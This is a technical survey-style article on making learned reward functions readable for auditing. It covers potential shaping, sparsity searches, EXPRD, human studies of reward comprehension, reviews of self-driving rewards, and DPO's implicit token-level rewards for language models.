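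They disguised each reward with three potentials: the distance to the goal along the grid, the negative of that distance, and a random number for each square. The random potential produced especially confusing plots. They then minimised the sparsity and smoothness objectives, representing the potential as a table with one entry per square.

In the Goal world, the search left the undisguised reward largely unchanged and turned all three disguised versions back into something close to it. This agrees with the arithmetic for longer corridors, since a list of mistakes for a hundred squares would be far from sparse. In the Path world, the search also recovered something close to the original, although that reward isn't sparse and has a fairly high L1 cost, and the disguised versions have even higher L1 costs. The L1 and logarithmic versions of the search gave very similar results.

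These tests show that the search can undo shaping when a simple equivalent reward exists. Learned rewards are harder because they may not be equivalent to anything simple. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for both worlds with the preference method of Christiano and colleagues and with AIRL. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, and an expert policy provided the demonstrations for AIRL.

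The learned rewards remained hard to read after preprocessing. In those learned from preferences, the goal square tended to stand out a little more, but the plots still looked very noisy. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true rewards, and no potential could make the two match.

The third test used mountain car, a hill-climbing task. Because it has infinitely many transitions, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during five episodes driven by an expert. One model learned from preferences based on the true reward, and another from preferences based on the true reward plus shaping with the optimal value function. The shaping imitates people who give credit for progress.

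Both models became significantly simpler, and the second improved more, as one would expect if much of its complexity came from shaping. Sparsity worked better than smoothness here, though some noise remained in both models. The plots cover only the states an expert visits, so a falsely high reward elsewhere, like the one Gleave and colleagues built into their Mirage reward, wouldn't appear before or after preprocessing.

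### Is the leftover noise a fault in the reward?

Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects the learned reward's errors accurately, because the same search can remove shaping when shaping is the only problem. They tested this in mountain car by disguising the true reward with three potentials. For the two simplest potentials, which were linear, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant with the logarithmic costs. For the third, more complex potential, it still simplified the reward considerably.

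This would let an auditor learn something even from an unreadable result. Before preprocessing, a plot might be messy only because a good reward has been shaped. If the plot is still messy afterwards, the learned reward probably isn't just a shaped version of a simple one. Jenner and Gleave draw this conclusion about their own gridworld models, and suggest that reward learning often produces a reward significantly different from what the user wanted.

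The argument depends on the search finding a potential close to the best one. In the control experiment, the search didn't fully remove the third disguise, and the L1 costs did worse on it than the logarithmic ones. When the potential is a neural network, some of the leftover noise could therefore be shaping that the search failed to find. The curl test could check this in a gridworld, but it requires the true reward.

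Real noise can also be harmless. For example, no potential can remove the corridor's bonus of 0.05 for stepping from A to B, but the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Leftover noise means that the learned reward differs from a simple one, and the auditor still has to work out whether the difference would change what the agent does.

A broader equivalence class might remove more of the noise, but Jenner and Gleave caution that the cleaner reward could have different optimal policies from the learned reward under some dynamics.

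### Designing a sparse reward from the start

Preprocessing searches for a readable version of a finished reward. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues consider a teacher who already has a correct reward and writes a new one to train an agent. The teacher wants the new reward to be sparse, as a stand-in for readability, and informative, so that the agent learns quickly. These aims conflict. For example, shaping with the optimal value function makes learning almost trivial, because the best action in every state also has the best immediate reward, but it gives nearly every state its own reward.

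Their method, EXPRD, measures how informative a reward is by how much worse a wrong action looks to an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. In the corridor, staying at A is worse than going to B by 0.09 in the long run. An agent that considers only the next reward sees no difference under the original reward, since both moves earn 0. With the advantages as rewards, the difference is the full 0.09 at this and every longer planning horizon. EXPRD adds up the shortfalls from the long-run difference over several horizons, and a lower total means a more informative reward.

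The teacher sets a budget, which is the number of states besides the goal that may have non-zero rewards. EXPRD chooses these states greedily, one at a time. At each step, it calculates the most informative reward that adding each remaining state would allow, then adds the state with the best result. It stops when the budget runs out. Throughout, it requires that any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one.

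Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where actions sometimes fail. The original reward is 10 for a single action at the goal. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the number of training episodes that a Q-learning agent needed to reach 95% of the full expected reward:

| Reward | States with non-zero rewards | Episodes needed |
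|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20,570 |
| Shaped with the optimal value function | 49 | 15 |
| Hand-written bonuses and penalties | 6 | Never reached |
| EXPRD, same states as the hand-written reward | 6 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, 3 extra states | 4 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, 5 extra states | 6 | 822 |
| EXPRD, no limit | 49 | 90 |

A reward on five well-chosen states makes learning 25 times faster than the original reward does. The hand-written reward gives +1 for the right action and −1 for wrong ones in five states that a person thought important, but it causes the agent to learn a worse policy. EXPRD can fix this without changing the states, but learning is much faster when the algorithm chooses them. It chose the doorways between the rooms without any hints about the layout.

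In a second task, the agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key before going to the goal. Agents learned nothing from the original reward but learned quickly from an EXPRD reward with five extra states. The EXPRD reward is large and positive for picking up the key, which a reader could easily recognise as a sensible subgoal.

However, EXPRD can't replace preprocessing for an auditor. The teacher has to know the correct reward and work out the optimal policies before designing a new reward, and an auditor with a learned reward doesn't have a correct one. EXPRD also gives a weaker guarantee than potential shaping, because some policies optimal under the old reward may not be optimal under the new one, and the ranking of the others can change. A person who reads an EXPRD reward learns what the agent in training will pursue, but not what else the original reward contained.

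Counting states also makes EXPRD's rewards look more readable than they are, since six states with four actions each can contain 24 different numbers. The original reward is the sparsest in the table, with one entry. EXPRD adds entries to speed up training, which makes the reward somewhat less simple to read.

### Later searches with other costs

Jenner and Gleave presented preprocessing at a workshop on cooperative AI and described the cost functions they chose as "likely far from optimal". Few researchers have tried to improve on them. In their 2025 survey of reward models, Yu and colleagues cite only Jenner and Gleave for rewriting a reward into an equivalent readable form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers preprocessing alongside attempts to design readable rewards directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, lists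 the interpretability of reward models as an open challenge.

Some later work uses the same kind of search for a different purpose. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, look for the potential that makes a reward easiest to learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning often has to solve a full training problem for each candidate reward, so an easier equivalent could save a great deal of computation. Their cost is a bound on how far ahead an agent has to plan, and its solution is a formula:

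Φ(s) = [highest action value in s under a random policy + V⋆(s)] / 2

In the corridor, this gives potentials of 0.78 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. The reward is 0.12 for moving from A to B, −0.298 for turning back, −0.078 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B, and 0 for reaching G. The L1 norm is 0.596, higher than for the optimal advantages. An auditor would see a bonus for going to B and none for reaching the goal, so the version that the formula gives for learning is one of the least readable.

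Cooke and colleagues tested the formula on a 5-by-5 grid with a deep Q-network and 500 random seeds. The network found the best policy sooner with the shaped reward than with the original. With a third reward, which came from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and had the same best policy, the network got stuck in one state instead of reaching the goal. The experiment supports the formula better than the derivation does, because the bound contains the logarithm of a product that is zero or negative at the recommended potential, where the logarithm is undefined. The formula also needs V⋆, which an agent could follow to the goal without a shaped reward, so Cooke and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

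*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* is closer to preprocessing. It searches the time-varying rewards that explain a demonstrated policy for one that minimises a chosen cost, such as the number of times the reward changes. For example, if a robot first heads for a charger and then for a door, the preferred explanation would have one reward for each phase and a single switch between them.

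Minimising a count is usually intractable, which is why Jenner and Gleave used the L1 norm and the logarithm instead, but the structure of this problem allows an exact solution. The algorithm starts at the last time step and finds the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, then does the same for the steps before it. Choosing the longest stretch each time gives the fewest changes, because a reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it. Mismatched values at the boundary between two stretches don't prevent this, because shaping with a fixed potential can absorb the difference. The algorithm needs a table of states, known dynamics and a fixed number of steps, so it wouldn't work directly on a large neural network.

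The same work also measures complexity by the number of features, or basic patterns, that rewards at different times share, since a reader has less to learn when there are fewer of them. There is no exact algorithm for minimizing this number, so the researchers replace it with an easier convex approximation, much as the L1 norm replaces the number of non-zero entries.

Other researchers try to make rewards readable without searching an equivalence class. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) learns the reward from preferences as a decision tree, which sorts each state through a limited number of branches. Policies trained on these trees often did about as well as policies trained on neural-network rewards. But the tree format doesn't determine which equivalent reward is learned. If people give credit for progress, the tree could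 still learn bonuses that amount to shaping.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) says that readable representations, in which it includes decision trees and preprocessing, can make a method perform worse. This is a fair concern when a tree replaces a more accurate network in training. It doesn't apply to preprocessing as Jenner and Gleave use it, since the agent can keep training on the original reward while the auditor reads the simplified one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the reward models behind chatbots, leaves the reward unchanged and traces its scores to parts of the network. Jenner and Gleave see preprocessing as a first step before using tools that explain a reward, because those tools would then have less shaping to explain.

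## Do simplified rewards help people find faults?

The case for auditing a simplified reward in place of the original depends on four premises:

1. What the simplification removes doesn't matter to the auditor.
2. What remains scores lower on the chosen cost.
3. A reward with a lower cost is easier to read.
4. People find more faults in a reward that is easier to read.

Potential shaping theory supports the first premise when the auditor wants to know which policies a reward favours and the tool's settings match those used in training. The search almost guarantees the second premise because it minimises the cost function, although the learned rewards in the gridworld experiments stayed noisy.

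There is much less evidence for the last two premises, which are about people. Jenner and Gleave concluded in 2022 that preprocessed rewards are often significantly easier to understand, but they judged this from the plots themselves and did not test it on other readers. No later study seems to have given people raw and simplified versions of the same reward and compared how well they did. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people read, chose or wrote rewards for other reasons.

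### Does a lower cost make a reward easier to read?

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tested whether a mathematical measure of complexity predicts how hard people find it to read a reward. In one experiment, 51 people recruited online saw heat maps of rewards on a 5-by-5 grid. Each map merged the 25 squares into one to eight regions. Participants ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

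Two numbers describe each map. Its complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that the regions carry about the squares. Its distortion is the average squared error in predicting the true rewards from the regions. To vary the two separately, Sanneman and colleagues included maps with regions that had nothing to do with the reward, such as vertical strips. A second experiment, with 47 people, replaced the squares with colours. The correlations were:

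| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, discontinuous | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

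The link between complexity and workload was significant in both experiments when the analysis pooled the two rewards in each and allowed for differences between participants. The paths were harder to predict in the colour experiment, perhaps because participants had to translate a colour map into a separate grid before planning a route. Some participants also found the best path by guessing.

So people do report more effort when a reward is more complex in this sense. But this complexity measure is different from the costs that preprocessing minimises, and the two can disagree. In the corridor, suppose one groups the moves that have equal rewards and gives all six moves equal weight. The complexity is then the average number of bits needed to say which group a move belongs to:

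| Version of the corridor's reward | L1 cost | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching G | 1 | 0.65 |
| −0.1 per step until G | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| The optimal advantages | 0.38 | 1.79 |
| Shaped with potentials −2, −1, 0 | 4.2 | 2.58 |

Both measures rate the shaped version as the worst, which is some support for removing shaping before reading. They put the other three in opposite orders. The measure with human evidence behind it favours the plain statement of the goal, while the L1 cost favours the list of mistakes. (Swapping one measure for the other wouldn't be simple. In a noisy learned reward nearly every number is different, so every version would have close to the maximum complexity unless someone rounded the numbers first.)

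Sanneman and colleagues compared complexity with effort, but not with understanding. In earlier experiments, described in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) found that when rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information also raised their workload. Explanations that grouped features were the next most effective and reduced workload when the reward was complex. In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) adds that the right grouping depends on the domain, the context and the user. If that also holds for equivalent rewards, no single cost function will pick the most readable version for everyone.

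### Do people find faults in rewards they can read?

The Hungry Thirsty task is a good test of this because its rewards are about as short as a reward can be. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct version gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

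Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this task. They had an hour, and could train agents and revise the numbers as they went. Even so, 53% submitted a reward that called for the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose these values:

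| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, never eating, because drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step without risking the −1. Each number still looks sensible, since the worst state has the lowest reward and the best state has the highest.

The participant had ranked the states by how good they were, as 83% of the experts did at some point. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main reason for the faulty rewards. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because a reader who judges each number separately can miss a fault in a table of any size.

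These experts were writing rewards, and auditing someone else's may be easier or harder. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a task closer to an audit. Eleven practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories in Hungry Thirsty, with video clips. They then compared pairs of reward functions and had to choose the one in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other one.

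| What the practitioners saw | Successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and an alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, the score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Six of the 11 practitioners (55%) did no better than chance when they had only the rewards to read, and one wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Three made no mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by favouring rewards that differed in scale or ranked states by their immediate reward.

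The alignment score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how often a reward orders pairs of trajectories as the expert does. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree, X pairs are tied only under the reward and Y pairs are tied only in the expert's ranking, the score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert watches three agents in the corridor. One walks to G, one idles at A, and one shuttles between A and B. The expert prefers the walk and rates the other two equally. With the faulty bonus of 0.5 for stepping from A to B, the returns are 1.4 for the walk, 0 for idling and 2.63 for shuttling. The reward's ranking matches the expert's for the walk and idling, reverses it for the walk and shuttling, and breaks the expert's tie between idling and shuttling, so the reward's score is 0.

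Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change this score if the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states, so nobody has to remove the shaping. The score also adds up the rewards, which many of the experts in Booth's study failed to do and which readers of a simplified reward still have to do themselves. However, someone has to rank trajectories first. Practitioners took about half as long to choose when they had the score, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't include the time spent ranking.

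In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a longer reward, for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the total reward their weights gave each clip in a pair, and so could check whether the expert's preferred clip scored higher. Six of them also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But the score mostly summarised comparisons that the other five could have counted themselves, which suggests that the way information is presented can matter a lot.

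The practitioners' improvement is the best available argument for the fourth premise, but it only partly applies. They improved when they received a summary of what a reward favours over whole trajectories, whereas preprocessing produces a different table of rewards for single steps.

### The same cost can hide a fault or reveal it

The corridor shows how loosely the cost and the visibility of a fault are connected. The table gives four equivalent versions of the reward with the faulty bonus of 0.5. Two of them have the lowest L1 cost possible when G's potential is 0:

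| Move | As written | Lowest cost, potentials 1.11, 1, 0 | Lowest cost, potentials 1.4, 1, 0 | Optimal advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.24 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.37 |
| Stay at G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.87 |

A reader who compares single numbers in the reward as written sees a small bonus for progress and a larger one for arriving, and may well approve. The version with potentials 1.11, 1 and 0 is no more alarming, since its only positive number is for moving towards the goal. In the version with potentials 1.4, 1 and 0, the only positive number is for turning back, which should worry any reader. Minimising the L1 cost does not favour either of these last two versions over the other.

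The optimal advantages have the highest cost of the four but show the fault most plainly, with a penalty of 1.37 for entering G. This is because calculating them already includes adding up the future rewards. For the correct reward, the same form hid the goal. People may need one version to learn what a reward is for and another to check what it will lead an agent to do. If so, a tool should show both, although calculating the advantages requires solving the task first.

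### What expert reviewers found

People can find faults by reading when they know what to look for. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used eight checks of their own to review the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars. They corresponded at length with the researchers behind many of these papers to find out exactly what the rewards were. Most, and often all, of the rewards failed the tests in the first three checks.

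The first check is for unsafe reward shaping. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used rewards that encouraged a way of driving instead of measuring its results, and another two arguably did. Examples include bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

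Preprocessing could help with this check. If a bonus is a difference of potentials, the search can remove it, and the reviewer needn't worry about it. The search can't remove a penalty for every lane change, because changing lanes and then changing back would incur the penalty while staying in lane would not. Any shaping that remains after a good search therefore needs attention. The reviewer still has to recognise it, though, and the search may have made that harder by spreading it over several other entries.

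The next two checks ask whether the reward orders trajectories as people would and how much risk it accepts. Knox and colleagues mostly reason about the totals for whole trajectories, because they judged that the consequences of these were easier to analyse than those of single rewards. An example from Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper shows why. A successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Nobody would struggle to read these three numbers, and they look reasonable. But if p is the chance of a crash, driving beats staying parked whenever

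10(1 − p) − 50p > 0

which is true for any p below 1/6. A car trained on this reward would set off even if it expected to crash on one drive in seven. The reviewer can do this calculation on any shaped version of the reward.

These checks take a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and considered it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in such a complex domain.

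### Reading learned rewards with other tools

A reward function that is a neural network has no list of bonuses to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such networks with saliency maps and handmade test inputs.

In one experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a grid. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The network was accurate, but the saliency map showed that it hardly used the image from before the move. The true rule needs that image, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The researchers guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

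They tested this guess by editing the images. When they deleted the goal block, the network gave a reward near 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. After they added a second goal block, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one of the two. With many goal blocks, it gave a negative reward. An agent trained on this network might destroy the goals if it could.

A simplified reward probably wouldn't have exposed this fault. On ordinary moves the network closely matched the true reward, so a plot of those moves would have shown a clean reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The fault appeared only on inputs someone had to think to try. Preprocessing makes the rewards in a plot easier to read, but the user still chooses which transitions to plot.

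Saliency maps also have the opposite weakness of drawing attention to differences that don't affect behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put a goal in both corners, the network's rewards changed to about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on these rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. In the video game Seaquest, the map showed that a learned reward relied mostly on the score display. Hiding the display made the reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display visible. An agent trained on the true reward without the display earned 934.

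Michaud and colleagues concluded that interpreting rewards requires methods that account for their mathematical structure, and preprocessing was a response to this need. They also warned that their own tools could create a false sense of security, because a tool that finds some faults may miss others. This warning also applies to tidy, simplified plots, perhaps more strongly.

Another approach replaces the reward with a simpler model. As Michaud and colleagues describe, a 2019 paper by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and ranked features by importance, both overall and for individual states. They proposed trusting the explanation if the two rankings agreed. But a fitted tree isn't equivalent to the original reward. If a network gives a falsely high reward in one rarely visited spot, a small tree may leave that spot out because it adds little to the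 average error. Preprocessing preserves the fault, even if the result is harder to read than a tree. Jenner and Gleave regard this as the major difference between the two approaches. Preserving the fault helps a reader only if it is still noticeable among the remaining noise, and neither paper measured that with independent readers.

### A study that would settle the question

A direct test would plant known faults in rewards, show different versions to different readers, and count what they find. It would also need harmless changes, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every fault. Small versions of the test items could come from the corridor and the experiments on learned rewards:

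| Planted change | Should the reader object? | What preprocessing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with potentials −2, −1, 0 | No | Remove it |
| Bonus of 0.05 for A to B | No, if the reward for G stays at 1 | Move it between entries, but not remove it |
| Bonus of 0.5 for A to B | Yes | Move it between entries, but not remove it |
| High reward in a place agents rarely visit | Yes | Keep it, though a plot of ordinary behaviour may omit it |
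| Reward that relies on a score display | Yes, if the display might change | Keep it, but not identify the cause |

Readers would see each reward in one of several forms, chosen at random: the raw reward, a canonical form, the result of a sparsity search, or that result with the removed potential beside it. If the canonical form worked as well as the search result, the search would be unnecessary. Another group should see only clips of an agent trained on the reward, since watching the agent is the usual alternative. The clips need careful selection for a fair comparison, because *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that people judged changes to an agent more accurately when side-by-side clips showed the most telling differences. Half of the faults should affect behaviour only after the environment changes, because reading a reward should have the greatest advantage over watching an agent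 for those faults.

A study would mainly measure the share of faults that readers detect, the share of harmless rewards that they wrongly reject, and the time they take. Simplification may reduce false alarms more than it improves detection. For example, the penalty of 0.19 for stepping back in the corridor looks suspicious but is harmless, and simplification removes it, so readers can't object to it. A study that counted only detected faults would miss this benefit.

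Readers should also have to say what an agent would do, so that they don't get credit for a lucky guess. Sanneman and colleagues' path-drawing task suits this purpose. It scores a path as

1 − (best return − return of the reader's path) / (best return − worst return)

using the reward that the reader is trying to understand. All shaped versions of a reward give the same score for the same path if the start is fixed and the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, so nobody gains or loses from the form they happened to see. Asking readers to recall the numbers would be unfair, since those differ between versions. A harder follow-up would ask them to correct the fault. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a real robot arm that measures something similar. It trains a reward on each participant's corrective demonstrations and then scores the trajectories that this reward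 selects by the true reward.

The study would have to be much larger than those with 11 practitioners. If readers judged 65% of raw rewards correctly and simplification raised this to 80%, the study would need about 135 independent judgements of each version, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. The readers should include both people who can already work out what a reward leads to, like the three who made no mistakes in Hungry Thirsty, and people who can't, because the two groups may need different versions.

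The test should use learned rewards as well as hand-made ones, because an auditor would mostly be reading learned rewards, which may stay noisy after the search. Hand-made rewards make the test too easy, since researchers can add shaping to a simple reward and then show that readers prefer it without the shaping. Researchers could plant faults in learned rewards by altering the preferences or demonstrations used for training, then train agents on those rewards to confirm that the faults are present.

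## Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers train reward models much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, except that people compare two written answers to the same prompt. The reward model takes the prompt x and a whole answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

An auditor may well want to inspect reward models for language models more than any gridworld reward. But when a reward model gives a single score to a whole answer, it has very little shaping to remove.

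### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to both scores cancels out, so no comparison between answers to the same prompt can detect it.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and the possible answers are "Rome", "Rome, Georgia" and "Milan", with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The model predicts that people will prefer "Rome" to "Milan" 88% of the time. It predicts the same if the scores are 102, 100 and 100.

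In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same chatbot. Developers usually train the chatbot's policy π to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from a reference model π_ref (normally the chatbot before this stage of training). Adding f(x) to the reward changes this objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

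Adding f(x), a function of the prompt x alone, to the reward is potential shaping in a task with one step. The prompt is the starting state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends. The potential at the end has to be 0, so shaping adds γ × 0 − Φ(x), which means f(x) = −Φ(x).

The auditor can choose only one number per prompt, because the other harmless changes are of no use here. The answer fully determines the outcome, so S′-redistribution has nothing to move. The auditor can't rescale the scores either, because doubling every score changes the predicted preferences and weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

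That offset can still affect training. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training signal can be very noisy without a suitable offset, and that earlier projects dealt with this by subtracting the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

### A standard form built from the policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

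r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves an equivalent reward. Every class therefore has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref), and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class has only one. If two such members differed by f(x), one policy would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

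In the example, let β = 1 and suppose the reference model answers "Rome" 40% of the time, "Rome, Georgia" 40% and "Milan" 20%. If the original scores are 2, 0 and 0, then Z is 3.56, and the best policy gives the three answers 83%, 11% and 6% of the time. The canonical scores are 0.73, −1.27 and −1.27. Original scores of 102, 100 and 100 give the same canonical scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this form into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model to fit the comparisons, so developers don't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning method.

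### Reading a policy as a reward

The rewritten reward has a meaningful zero, since an answer scores 0 if training leaves its probability unchanged. The score of 0.73 for "Rome" means that training makes that answer e^0.73, or about 2.1, times as likely. A different reference model would move the scores of all answers to a prompt up or down together.

A score below zero doesn't mean that people disliked the answer, though. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the average canonical score of the reference model's own answers is minus β times a KL divergence, so this average can't be positive. In the example it is −0.47. They add that if developers first train the reference model on the preferred answers, as they often do, the scores of those answers should fall during DPO.

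A bigger drawback is that the rewritten reward only describes the chatbot's behaviour, as the logarithm of a policy does in inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to know why "Rome" scores 0.73 learns only that the chatbot now says "Rome" more often.

Sampling from the policy may not show an auditor what the reward favours. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model in the DPO form to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the model picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct route itself.

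Their theory explains how this can happen. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the policy may only need to make correct answers exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy may find one only once in about 45,000. An auditor who read a few hundred samples would probably not see any of the highest-reward answers.

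The DPO form can represent any class exactly, but a network trained in this form may learn a different reward than a conventional reward model trained on the same comparisons. A conventional reward model calculates a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Razin and colleagues compared the two forms using the same data and six starting models with one to eight billion parameters. The DPO form tended to be less accurate when they paraphrased or translated the answers, although it did as well or better on mathematics and code. They attribute the lower accuracy to its reliance on particular words. Raising the score of one wording may not change the score of another wording with the same meaning, or may even lower it.

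### One token at a time

A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One can treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Each action adds its token to the text with certainty, and γ is normally 1. Shaping can now change the reward in many more ways, because every partial answer can have its own potential.

Rafailov and colleagues therefore widened the definition of equivalence in their 2024 paper to potential shaping with γ = 1. They show that

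β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s)

where π is the best policy and V⋆ is the optimal value function, both for the penalised problem. The score that DPO implies for each token is thus an optimal advantage, the same form that turned the corridor's reward into a list of mistakes. Comparisons of whole answers to the same prompt can't distinguish it from r.

They illustrate this with a summary of a forum post about a job offer. After training a model on comparisons of whole summaries, they changed the offer in the summary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two false statements. This result comes from a handful of examples that the researchers judged by eye, and they call for a larger study.

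The token view also makes it possible to look for faults by search, which works better than sampling. Searching for the most probable answer under the best policy is the same as searching for the answer with the highest reward after the penalty. When Rafailov and colleagues kept five candidate texts at each step of the search, the summaries improved. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and worse, which suggests that the learned reward overvalues length.

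### Splitting one score into increments

A conventional reward model can also produce token scores, because developers can run it on an unfinished answer. The score of a token is then the change it causes:

increment for token k = r(x, answer up to token k) − r(x, answer up to token k − 1)

Rewarding each token by how much it changes the score is also potential shaping. The original reward is r(x, y), the score of the whole answer, for the last token and 0 for every other token. Let Φ be the score of the partial answer, with Φ = 0 once the answer has ended. Shaping changes the reward to 0 + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each earlier token and r(x, y) + 0 − Φ(s) for the last, which in both cases is the change in score from adding that token. The total is r(x, y) − Φ(x), or r(x, y) if an empty answer scores 0.

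The table shows three equivalent token rewards for the question about Italy. The reference model writes "Rome" 80% of the time and then adds ", Georgia" half the time. For the last column, the score of a partial answer is the average final score when the reference model finishes it, and an empty answer scores 0:

| Token | Whole score at the end | DPO form | Increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
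| Stop after "Rome" | 2 | 0.57 | 1 |
| ", Georgia" (and stop) | 0 | −1.43 | −1 |
| "Milan" (and stop) | 0 | −1.27 | 0 |

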